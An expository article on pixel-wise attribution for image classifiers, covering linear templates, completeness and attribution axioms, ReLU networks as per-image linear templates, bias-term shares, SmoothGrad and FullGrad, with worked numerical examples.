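# Pixel-wise attribution: explaining an image classifier's decision as a sum over pixels

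## Linear templates and sums over pixels

Pixel-wise attribution explains the decision of an image classifier, a program that assigns images to categories such as "cat" or "tumour". The classifier bases its decision on a number for each category, and an attribution method divides that number among the pixels of the image. This produces a second image of the same size, with positive values at pixels that raised the number and negative values at pixels that lowered it. The coloured version is often called a heatmap. Engineers use heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on the object or something else in the picture, and in medicine heatmaps can show a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation.

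A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so its output is already a sum over pixels and needs no attribution method. Neural networks are not linear, and pixel-wise attribution methods are attempts to write their output in the same form.

### Images, scores and layers

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, with zero for black and larger numbers for lighter greys, and a colour image has three per pixel. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small test images, has 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, has 150,528 numbers. The symbol x stands for the whole list and xᵢ for the value of pixel i.

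The classifier computes a score f(x), one number for one class, from x and compares it with a threshold. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) sets the threshold at zero, so a positive score means "present" and a negative score means "absent". A classifier with many classes computes a score for each and often converts the scores into probabilities. Attribution usually starts from the score before that conversion, because each probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Deep-learning researchers call the score a logit, and decision theorists call it a test statistic.

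A neural network arrives at its score through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias term. Training consists of adjusting these weights and bias terms. In many image networks the unit then applies ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), an operation that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The output of unit j is therefore

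aⱼ = ReLU(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ), with ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Without ReLU, the score in such a network would be a plain weighted sum over pixels. Each layer would compute weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and weighted sums of weighted sums are themselves weighted sums, so a hundred layers could compute no more than one.

The gradient is a list of derivatives, one per pixel. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when pixel i gets slightly brighter and all the others stay the same.

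### The linear case

A linear classifier has one layer, one unit and no ReLU:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

Each pixel has one weight, so the weights form an image, called the template. The template is also the gradient, and it is the same for every input.

For example, a classifier might detect a bright left-hand column in 2×2-pixel images. Its template has weight 2 at each left-hand pixel and −1 at each right-hand pixel, and its bias term is −1.

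| Pixel | Value xᵢ | Weight wᵢ | Product wᵢxᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Top right | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The products add up to 3, and the bias term lowers the score to 2. That is above zero, so the classifier accepts the image.

The two left-hand pixels have the same weight, but the top one contributes 6 to the score and the bottom one contributes nothing. If they swap values, so that the top one is black and the bottom one is at 3, the template and the score stay the same, but the 6 now comes from the bottom pixel. A map made from the weights alone would not show this change. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) calls a map of the weights, squared or without their signs, a sensitivity analysis. It shows how strongly the score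 would respond to a change at each pixel, whereas the product of weight and pixel value also depends on what is in the image. The difference appears in deep networks too. For a photograph of a scooter, the paper's sensitivity map had large values on the empty street, because adding something like a motorbike there would have raised the "scooter" score, even though the empty street was not evidence of a scooter.

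Three calculations confirm that the product is the top-left pixel's contribution to the score. Setting the pixel to zero (occlusion) lowers the score from 2 to −4, a drop of 6. Adding only that pixel to an all-black image (insertion) raises the score from −1 to 5, again by 6. Multiplying the pixel's value by its entry in the gradient (gradient times input) also gives 6. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) shows that these three rules agree whenever the function is a weighted sum plus a constant, and that otherwise they may differ. The paper deals with concepts, such as "stripes", instead of pixels, but the algebra is the same. Much of the difficulty with neural networks comes from disagreement between the rules, because the effect of removing one pixel then depends on which other pixels are still there.

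Even in the linear case the product contains an assumption, namely that the value zero means "nothing here". Blame works by comparison: Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that whoever assigns an outcome to a cause has in mind, at least implicitly, what would have happened without the cause. The image that plays this part is the reference image, or baseline, and the product wᵢxᵢ tacitly uses an all-black one. With a general reference image x′ the sum becomes

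f(x) − f(x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

and the bias term cancels. Suppose the reference is a uniform grey with the value 1 everywhere. The four contributions are then 4, 0, −2 and −1, which add up to 1, the difference between the score of the image (2) and that of the grey square (1). The black pixel at the bottom left used to contribute nothing. It now counts against the class, because it is darker than the reference at a place where the template is positive.

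Many programs shift pixel values before passing them to the classifier, for instance so that zero stands for medium grey. If the classifier's bias term compensates for the shift, every score stays the same, but the products of weights and pixel values change. Contributions measured from a reference image stay the same, provided that the reference is shifted too.

### Templates in decision theory and psychophysics

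The idea of a template is older than neural networks. In statistical decision theory, an observer, human or mechanical, turns noisy data into one number and compares it with a threshold. Leroux, Leahy and colleagues (2024), in *Defining metrics of visual acuity from theoretical models of observers*, apply this to reading eye charts. Their linear observer multiplies the visual image by a template, sums the result over the whole image and picks one of two letters. If the noise is independent from point to point, the best template is the difference between the images of the two letters. If the noise is correlated between pixels, the best template is the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix times the target, a formula given by Abbey and Eckstein (2014) in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*. This template can also have nonzero weights at pixels outside the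 target, called suppressors, which help to cancel noise.

Experimental psychologists can record an observer's answers but cannot directly inspect the template behind them. The "classification images" technique estimates the template from the observer's mistakes. On each trial, the observer views new random noise, with or without a faint target, and says whether the target was there. The experimenter groups the noise images by the observer's answer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other.

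The method began in hearing research. In 1965 Albert Ahumada, then a graduate student and later at NASA, looked for traces of people's yes-or-no answers in tape-recorded noise. He brought the technique to vision in 1996, using a task of judging whether two line segments lay at the same height. The left line never moved, so an ideal template would have had weights only around the right one. The template estimated from one observer's 1,600 trials had weights around both, which suggests that the observer was comparing the two lines.

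Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, proves that the procedure works for a linear observer. Noise that is Gaussian, independent and equally strong at every pixel has the same distribution along every direction in the space of images, so we can rotate the axes so that the first lies along the template. The observer's answer then depends on the noise only through its component on that axis. Sorting the trials by answer therefore shifts the average noise along the first axis and leaves it at zero on all the others. When we rotate the axes back, the average noise image for each answer is a multiple of the template. The proof assumes a linear observer, and Abbey and Eckstein caution that the estimate may be distorted for any other kind.

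With enough trials, such averages can look like recognizable objects. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues, 2014) showed online workers pictures generated from 150,000 samples of pure noise and asked whether they saw a car. The noise was in a set of computed image features rather than in the pixels, and a program turned those features into pictures. The average of the samples that got a "yes" resembled a car on a dark road under a lighter sky.

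Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the technique to neural networks. They fed a million noise images to a network that read MNIST digits with 99.2% accuracy, then averaged the images it assigned to each digit. Most of the ten averages were recognisable as digits, but they worked poorly as templates. A classifier that multiplied each test image by the ten averages and chose the largest sum was right 25.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Only part of that failure reflects the network's non-linearity, because a good deal is also lost in estimating the templates. The same procedure applied to a logistic regression, which is linear, produced templates that were right 47.6% of the time, while the regression's actual weights, used in the same way, were right 83.8% of the time. Still, a network that combines its pixels non-linearly has no single template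 to find, so an account of its decisions has to be able to change from one image to the next.

### From the template to the pixel map

Sengupta and Anastasio (2023), in *A Test Statistic Estimation-based Approach for Establishing Self-interpretable CNN-based Binary Classifiers*, take the step from linear to non-linear classifiers in two equations. The first is the linear case, with the score written as the sum over all pixels of template times input. (They set the bias term to zero, which costs nothing, since one can move the threshold instead.) The second keeps the sum and replaces the product with something more general:

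f(x) = Σᵢ Tᵢ(x)

T is a function that takes an image and returns an image of the same size. T(x) is the pixel map of x, and Tᵢ(x) is pixel i's share of the score. For a linear classifier without a bias term, wᵢxᵢ is one such share. For a deep network, Sengupta and Anastasio train a second network to produce T(x), which they call an equivalency map.

Bach and colleagues had started from almost the same equation in 2015, but with an "approximately equal" sign. They read a positive value in the map as evidence that the structure is present and a negative value as evidence that it is absent. They say the score measures the distance from f(x) = 0, where the classifier is most uncertain. For a classifier that outputs a probability between 0 and 1, they first subtract 0.5.

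In the linear case, a pixel's share of the score depends only on that pixel, but in the general equation Tᵢ(x) may depend on every pixel in the image. It usually has to, because if each share depended only on its own pixel, the classifier would be a sum of one-pixel functions, and few useful classifiers have that form. The value at a pixel is therefore a share of a score that many pixels jointly determine. For example, if f(x) = x₁x₂ and both pixels equal 1, the score is 1, but it would be 0 if either pixel were 0. The function does not determine how much of that score to assign to each pixel.

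### Why the sum does not fix the map

A map satisfies completeness if its values add up to the score, or to the score minus that of a reference image. Completeness defines this approach, but by itself it barely constrains how the score is divided among the pixels.

Let T be a complete pixel map for f, and let Z be any function from images to images whose values always add up to zero. Then

Σᵢ [Tᵢ(x) + Zᵢ(x)] = f(x) + 0 = f(x)

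so T + Z is also a complete pixel map for f. Every alternative arises in this way, since two maps with the same sum differ by an image that sums to zero. With n pixels, one can choose n − 1 of the values at will and use the last to make up the total. Sengupta and Anastasio's retinal scans have 256 × 256 pixels, which means one equation and 65,535 free numbers.

Bach and colleagues make the problem vivid with a rule that is complete and plainly wrong. Written for a linear classifier, it gives each pixel a part of the score in proportion to the size of its product, ignoring the sign:

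Tᵢ(x) = f(x) · |wᵢxᵢ| / Σⱼ |wⱼxⱼ|

(If all the products are zero, each pixel gets an equal part of the bias term.) The fractions add up to one, so the map adds up to the score. But every non-zero value has the same sign as the score, so every contributing pixel appears to be evidence for the class when the classifier predicts it, and evidence against the class otherwise.

In the four-pixel example, the absolute values of the products add up to 9 and the score is 2, so the top-left pixel gets 2 × 6/9, or 1.33. The two right-hand pixels also get positive values, though both lower the score. Changing the bias term from −1 to −4 lowers the score to −1 and the top-left pixel's value to −0.67, even though the pixel and its weight haven't changed.

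Bach and colleagues propose Tᵢ(x) = wᵢxᵢ + b/n as a more sensible rule for the linear case. It gives each pixel the product of its weight and value, plus an equal share of the bias term. The table compares this rule with the same-sign rule and two other maps. One adds the zero-sum image (−6, 0, 6, 0) to the map this rule produces, and the other divides the score evenly among the pixels.

| Pixel | Product plus b/4 | With the zero-sum image added | Same-sign rule | Even division |
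|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5.75 | −0.25 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| Top right | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | −0.25 | 5.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | −2.25 | −2.25 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second map puts nearly all the positive evidence on a black pixel. Even the first map is partly arbitrary, because the bias term belongs to no pixel and the −0.25 at the bottom left comes only from assigning that constant to pixels.

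Methods used in practice also disagree, though some do not aim at completeness. Sengupta and Anastasio ran six well-known methods on a single classifier and a single simulated mammogram, and got several different but plausible pictures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six methods to four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the parts of the same input was below 0.5.

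### Conditions for choosing among maps

To narrow the choice, researchers impose further conditions on the rule that produces the map. Sundararajan and colleagues set out most of the ones in common use:

- **Completeness:** the values add up to the score, or to the score minus that of the reference image.
- **Sensitivity:** if the image and the reference differ in one pixel and their scores differ, that pixel gets a value other than zero.
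- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same score to every possible image also give the same maps, however different they are inside.
- **Symmetry:** two pixels get equal values if swapping them never changes the score and they are equal to each other both in the image and in the reference.
- **A stated reference:** the map comes with the image against which it measures contributions.

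Nearly every list includes two more conditions. The dummy condition requires a value of zero for any pixel that the score does not depend on. Linearity requires that if one classifier's score is a weighted sum of two others' scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues show this using a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input. Both methods attribute none of the change in score between x = 0 and x = 2 to the network's only input.

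The same paper treats sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. That holds for the paper's own method, in which a pixel equal to its reference value always gets zero, but not for complete maps in general. Suppose a rule uses a black reference and swaps the products of the two left-hand pixels in the four-pixel image. The sum is still always correct, but if only the top-left pixel is lit, the rule attributes the whole change in the score to the bottom-left pixel, which is black.

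Implementation invariance matters in practice because networks often have more weights than they need, so two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function. If the two networks had different attribution maps, the maps would partly reflect accidents of training. Not everyone treats the condition as a requirement, and methods that pass the score back through the network layer by layer generally violate it.

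For linear classifiers, the conditions allow only one attribution. A linear score is a sum of one-pixel functions wᵢxᵢ and a constant. For each one-pixel function, the dummy condition makes the map zero everywhere except at pixel i, and completeness then requires the value there to be wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The constant's map is zero everywhere. Linearity requires the map of the full score to be the sum of these maps, so each pixel receives its weight times its difference from the reference. Dividing the score evenly violates the dummy condition because it gives credit to pixels of weight zero. The same-sign rule satisfies the dummy condition and completeness but violates linearity.

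For non-linear classifiers, the same conditions allow more than one attribution rule. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) add a fourth condition to completeness, linearity and the dummy condition. It requires that no pixel get a negative value if moving from the reference towards the image can never lower the score. For smooth functions, the rules that satisfy all four conditions are exactly the path rules and their averages. A path rule follows a route from the reference to the image on which no pixel reverses direction, and credits each pixel with the score changes it causes along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that the straight route, which defines integrated gradients, was the only one to preserve symmetry. Others found counterexamples to parts of the argument, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn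 rebuilt it with additional conditions. One of these is affine scale invariance, the requirement discussed earlier for shifted pixel values. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022) explains that shifting or stretching the input and the reference, with the model adjusted to match, should leave the attributions unchanged.

An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much the attribution depends on the route from the reference to the input. Let the score be the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x = (1, 3) and a reference of (0, 0). If both inputs grow together in a straight line, x₁ is always the smaller and gets the whole score of 1. If they grow one after the other, the score changes only when the second input rises, so that input gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each input one half. Both answers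 satisfy completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance and symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues, whose own method gives the first answer, concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They sort these into five choices, which papers often leave unstated. Two are the reference and the path from the reference to the image. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at x = (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input one half when it starts from (0, 0), but from (1, 0) it gives everything to the second input, the only one that changes. Methods that treat inputs as present or absent also need a value function, which sets the score when some inputs are absent. It can replace the absent inputs with fixed values or with values that are likely given the rest. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, fixed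 values can produce an input such as (1, 0), which would never occur in practice. Methods that test a classifier on altered copies of the image depend on a perturbation distribution, which determines what alterations they try and how often. The fifth choice is the conservation rule, which methods that work backwards through the network use to determine what quantity they pass from layer to layer.

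The authors think a question such as "which of these two maps is correct?" usually has no answer until someone fixes these choices. This is convincing for the product x₁x₂, where each map is a correct answer to a different question. But some maps are wrong under any choice of reference. The same-sign rule produces such maps for a linear classifier, because it credits a pixel with raising a score that the pixel lowers.

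### A network with two pixels

A very small network is enough to tell the main methods apart. It has two pixels, two hidden units and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f(x) = 2h₁ + h₂

The first unit is active when the two pixels sum to more than 1, and the second unit is active when the first pixel is brighter than the second pixel. The network's only bias term is the −1 inside the first unit.

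The input is x = (2, 1). The first unit receives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which is positive, so ReLU leaves it alone and h₁ = 2. The second receives 2 − 1 = 1, so h₂ = 1. The score is

f(2, 1) = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Darkening the image shows that the network is not linear. An all-black image gives h₁ = ReLU(−1) = 0 and h₂ = 0, so its score is 0. At half brightness, x = (1, 0.5), both units output 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. A linear classifier that gave the black image 0 and the original image 5 would give the half-brightness image 2.5.

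A pixel map for this image consists of two numbers. With the black image, whose score is zero, as reference, completeness requires them to add up to 5. The maps (5, 0), (2.5, 2.5) and (8, −3) all satisfy this requirement.

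## The template a ReLU network applies to one image

A ReLU network has a template for each image rather than one for all images. Once we know which units an image switches on and which ones ReLU sets to zero, the rest of the calculation is just multiplying by fixed weights and adding fixed constants, so the network scores that image exactly as a linear classifier would.

### From switches to a template

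The image (2, 1) switches on both hidden units of the two-pixel network, so we can drop the ReLUs and multiply out:

f(x) = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 2

The template for this image is (3, 1). Multiplying it by the pixel values gives the map (6, 1), which adds up to 7, while the score is 5. The difference of −2 comes from the first unit's bias of −1, which has a weight of 2 in the score.

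Other images switch on other units and get other templates:

| Units on | Images | Score | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ | 3x₁ + x₂ − 2 | (3, 1) |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ < x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | (2, 2) |
| Second only | x₁ + x₂ < 1, x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) |
| Neither | x₁ + x₂ < 1, x₁ < x₂ | 0 | (0, 0) |

Each row describes a region in the space of images, and all images in a region share a template. The half-brightness image (1, 0.5) lies in the same region as (2, 1), so the same formula gives its score of 1.5.

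The same steps work at any depth. Take a network with two hidden layers. Let A₁ and A₂ be the tables of weights leading into them, c₁ and c₂ their bias terms, v the weights leading to the score and c₃ the final bias term. Let D₁ and D₂ be tables that multiply the output of each unit by 1 if it is on and by 0 if it is off. Then

f(x) = v D₂(A₂ D₁(A₁x + c₁) + c₂) + c₃ = W(x)x + b(x)

W(x) = v D₂A₂D₁A₁

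b(x) = v D₂A₂D₁c₁ + v D₂c₂ + c₃

where W(x)x is short for Σᵢ Wᵢ(x)xᵢ. The image affects W and b only through the switches in D₁ and D₂.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat the other common layers the same way in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*. A convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, is a weighted sum in which most weights are zero. Max-pooling keeps the largest number in each small patch, so for a given image it is a table of ones and zeros. Batch normalisation rescales numbers using averages from training, which are constant once training ends, so the layer only multiplies and adds.

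As in the linear case, the template is also the gradient. Unless some ReLU receives exactly zero, a tiny change to a pixel leaves every switch where it was. W and b then stay the same, and the derivative of the score with respect to pixel i is Wᵢ(x). A program can compute the whole template in one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to find derivatives. Multiplying by the image gives gradient times input:

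Tᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Li and colleagues point out that for smooth variants of ReLU, such as GELU, the gradient no longer equals the template, so they have to compute the template layer by layer.

Gradient times input is complete for a ReLU network without bias terms. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove this from the fact that multiplying every pixel by a positive number k multiplies the score by k. Differentiating f(kx) = k f(x) with respect to k, at k = 1, gives Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x). If we delete the −1 from the two-pixel network, the score of (2, 1) becomes 7, and the map also sums to 7. Sarpong and Commey overlook this case when they list gradient times input as complete only for linear classifiers. In ReLU networks without bias terms, the simplest rule for passing the score back layer by layer produces the same map.

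Multiplying by the pixel values gives any pixel with a value of zero an attribution of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If zero stands for black, the ball can never appear in the map, however much the classifier depends on it. The multiplication can also add an edge from the photograph to the map where the gradient has none.

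### Networks as template matchers

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, use this formula to describe deep networks as template-matching machines. They treat the network as a spline, a function assembled from simple pieces, and the image determines which piece applies. A classifier with ten classes has ten templates for each image. It multiplies each template by the image, adds the constants and picks the class with the largest total. Decision theorists call such a template a matched filter, and a bank of them is the best classifier for known signals in independent Gaussian noise. Unlike the network's templates, which depend on the image, a matched filter is normally fixed in advance.

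The network selects its templates in stages. ReLU and max-pooling both take a maximum, so each layer keeps the option with the largest value. Balestriero and Baraniuk call this procedure greedy, because choosing the largest value in an early layer may not lead to the largest score. It always does if no weight after the first layer is negative. The two-pixel network meets this condition, so its score is always the largest of the four expressions in the table. For the image (2, 1), the expressions equal 5, 4, 1 and 0, so the score is 5.

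Balestriero and Baraniuk derived the best templates for an idealised network that can assign any templates to each training image, subject to a limit on their total size. If all the images, treated as vectors, have the same length, the best template for the correct class is a positive multiple of the image. The templates for the other classes are negative multiples, one ninth as large when there are ten classes, so such a network has memorised its training set. In the real networks they tested, the templates bore some resemblance to an "8" or an aeroplane, but could also look incoherent.

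Their experiments suggest that a network can classify images using templates alone if it has to learn that way. A network they trained without bias terms or batch normalisation classified 99.4% of MNIST test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 80.6% for the same design trained with both. But when they removed the constant b(x) from the network trained with both, its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 34.6%.

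### The linear interpreter

*A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters* (Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for extracting templates from existing networks. The tool runs two inputs through the network side by side. The first is processed normally, and each non-linear unit does to the second whatever it did to the first. A ReLU multiplies by the same one or zero. Max-pooling selects the same positions, even if the second input's largest values are elsewhere. Units that normally rescale an image by its own mean and spread use the first input's mean and spread for both.

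The second input therefore goes through a linear system, which the paper calls the linear interpreter of the first image. Feeding it an all-black image gives b(x). Feeding it an image with a single pixel set to 1 gives b(x) plus that pixel's weight. If we freeze the two-pixel network at (2, 1), the all-black image gives 2 × (−1) + 0 = −2 and (1, 0) gives 2 × 0 + 1 = 1, so the first pixel's weight is 1 − (−2) = 3.

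The real network gives a black reference image a score of 0, so the constant b(x) is not that image's score. Subtracting the black image's score from the score of x does not make the map complete, because the map (6, 1) adds up to 7, but the score of x is 5 both before and after the subtraction.

In large classifiers, this constant makes up most of the score. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues measured its share for 100 images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The standard deviations come from their appendix.

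| Network | Average share of the score from bias terms | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.5% | 15.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.1% | 16.9 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 84.3% | 11.0 |
| VGG-19 | 85.5% | 10.9 |
| Inception v3 | 91.6% | 8.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 95.0% | 4.0 |

The paper says the share rises with network quality, but according to its appendix, this holds only within the VGG and SqueezeNet families. Among the ResNets, the 34-layer version has a larger share (83.7%) than the 152-layer one.

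Li and colleagues classified images using only the template part, W(x)x, or only the constant, b(x). For small networks on MNIST, the template part was almost as accurate as the full network. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the template part was right 5.6% of the time and the constant 58.9%, compared with 76.7% for the two together. They trace the constant mainly to batch normalisation, since the convolutions in these networks had no bias terms.

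b(x) can be used to recognise objects because it is constant only within a region. The image determines which units are on, and so which bias terms reach the score. Pixels influence the decision by turning units on or off, but gradient times input leaves this influence out of their attributions.

As in the linear case, shifting the pixel values changes the map and the share left to the constant. If we subtract 1 from every pixel value and adjust the two-pixel network to compensate, the image (2, 1) becomes (1, 0). The template is still (3, 1) and the score is still 5, but the map is now (3, 0) and the constant is +2. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this effect with two MNIST networks, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and one for values from −1 to 0, which had identical gradients but different gradient-times-input maps. The 80% or 90% in the table therefore depends on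 both the network and which pixel value is set to zero.

### Pixel discussions and pixel votes

To produce a map that accounts for the whole score, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues take the bias terms of the active units, pass them backwards along the weights to the image, and add the result to the template's contribution. They then rescale the map so that its values add up to the score. They call it a "pixel discussion".

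In the two-pixel network, propagating the bias term of −1 back through two weights of 1 adds −1 to each pixel. This changes the map from (6, 1) to (5, 0), which already sums to 5. Dividing the total of −2 in proportion to the original map would give about (4.3, 0.7), which has the same sum. The final rescaling also makes the total less meaningful, because any map with a nonzero sum can be scaled to match a given score.

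The pixel discussions did not work as heatmaps, because their largest values often lay outside the object and positive and negative values alternated between neighbouring pixels. Comparing the maps for all thousand classes and assigning each pixel to the class in which it had the highest value gave a clearer picture. The paper calls this a vote. In a photograph of a cougar, the votes for "cougar" fell on distinctive features of the animal. In another photograph, the votes for "strawberry" traced the red shape of the fruit.

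The paper concludes from this that classifiers use pixel-wise voting, in which the label with the most votes wins. The evidence for this is weaker than the pictures suggest, because the network adds up values instead of counting votes, so a few pixels with large values could outweigh many with small ones. The paper also examines images altered with adversarial noise, a faint pattern designed to cause mistakes. When the attack worked, few pixels voted for the class that the network now chose. The paper suggests that the attack scatters the votes over all thousand classes.

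### Noise, and averaging it away

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. To find the cause, Smilkov and colleagues moved in small steps from an image to a slightly noisy copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivative of the score with respect to a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

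This can happen because units switch on and off. The images (2, 1.99) and (2, 2.01) lie on either side of the line where the second unit of the two-pixel network turns off. Their scores are nearly equal, at 5.99 and 6.02, but their templates are (3, 1) and (2, 2), so the map jumps from (6, 1.99) to (4, 4.02). The score of a ReLU network changes continuously across such a line, but its gradient does not, and a large network has many such lines.

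Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) says it is uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method. The template is the exact multiplier that the network applies to that image, so it is not a faulty measurement. But the multiplier holds only in a tiny region, while the decision stays the same far beyond it, so it is doubtful whether the multiplier explains the decision.

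SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, replaces the gradient at one image with an average over n noisy copies:

(1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a fresh image of Gaussian noise. *SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends a noise level of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. These settings were chosen by eye because there was no correct map to compare with.

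*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, with unlimited copies, the average is the gradient of a different function, the score blurred over nearby images. Sarpong and Commey add that this holds only if the gradients keep their signs. Many programs average absolute values instead, so their result is not the gradient of any smoothed score.

Averaging also changes the sum. Suppose we use two noisy copies of (2, 1), which are (1.4, 1.6) and (2.6, 0.4). Their templates are (2, 2) and (3, 1), which average to (2.5, 1.5). Multiplying this average by the original image gives (5, 1.5), and adding the constant of −2 gives 4.5, whereas the original score is 5. If we instead multiply each template by its own noisy copy before averaging, we get (5.3, 1.8), and adding −2 gives 5.1, the average of the two copies' scores (4 and 6.2). With smoothing, gradient times input and the constant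 can therefore still add up to a score, but it is the smoothed score.

An alternative that takes less computation is to blur the finished map. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports that this can greatly improve how well gradient times input locates objects, particularly in networks without batch normalisation. Blurring moves values between neighbouring pixels and, away from the borders, preserves their sum. However, it also assigns some of the score to pixels that did not contribute to it.

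### Completeness against weak dependence

The bias terms also lead to an impossibility result by Srinivas and Fleuret about two requirements for a map. Weak dependence requires that, within a region where the network is linear, the map depend only on that region's template and constant, so it must be the same for every image in the region. The gradient satisfies this. Their version of completeness requires that the score can be recovered from the map and the image. This is looser than requiring the values to add up to the score, since it allows any formula for the recovery.

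No map can satisfy both for piecewise-linear functions in general. With n pixels, the function in each region has n weights and one constant, but the map has only n values. Some pair of networks with different weights or constants must therefore have the same map. Any recovery formula would then give them the same score on every image in the region, but two different linear functions cannot agree throughout a region. (The argument assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights; otherwise one value could store the digits of two numbers.) The conflict disappears without bias terms.

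Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with integrated gradients, the path rule that follows a straight line. Their function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both pixels are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a black reference, integrated gradients assigns (2.5, 3.5) to the image (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) to (2, 2) and (10, 6) to (4, 4). The second pixel gets the larger share in the first image and the first pixel gets it in the last, although all three images have the template (3, 1). They find this counter-intuitive. A defender of integrated gradients could reply that most of the darkest image's score comes from the part of the path where the second pixel has the larger weight, and that a method for dividing up the score should reflect this.

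Their own answer is to stop forcing everything into n numbers. The full gradient keeps the template and adds one number for each bias term bₖ in the network:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ

For the image (2, 1), the two-pixel network gives 6 + 1 + (−1) × 2 = 5. In the earlier one-input example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ReLU outputs 0 at x = 2, so the whole score of 1 is attributed to the constant term.

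This is exact, but it is no longer a pixel map. To draw one, Srinivas and Fleuret use the fact that each bias term in a convolutional layer acts at every position, so its contributions form an image. To make their FullGrad map, they take the absolute values of these images, rescale them, enlarge them to the size of the input and add them to the gradient-times-input map, which they process in the same way. The sum no longer equals the score, and the map omits the bias terms of layers without a spatial layout. Taking absolute values also hides evidence against a class. A version that kept the signs worked better when the task was to turn an "8" into a "3" by deleting pixels.

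### The same probabilities from different gradients

All of this takes the class score as given. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the score itself is partly arbitrary. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities is the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

If we add the same function g(x) to every class score, each exponential in the softmax is multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities and the training loss therefore stay the same for every image. But the gradient of every class score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

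Suppose the two-pixel network has a second class whose score is always 0, and we add g(x) = −3x₁ to both scores. For the image (2, 1), the scores change from 5 and 0 to −1 and −6. The difference is still 5, so the probabilities don't change. But the template for the first class changes from (3, 1) to (0, 1), and its map changes from (6, 1) to (0, 1), so the first pixel goes from having most of the credit to having none.

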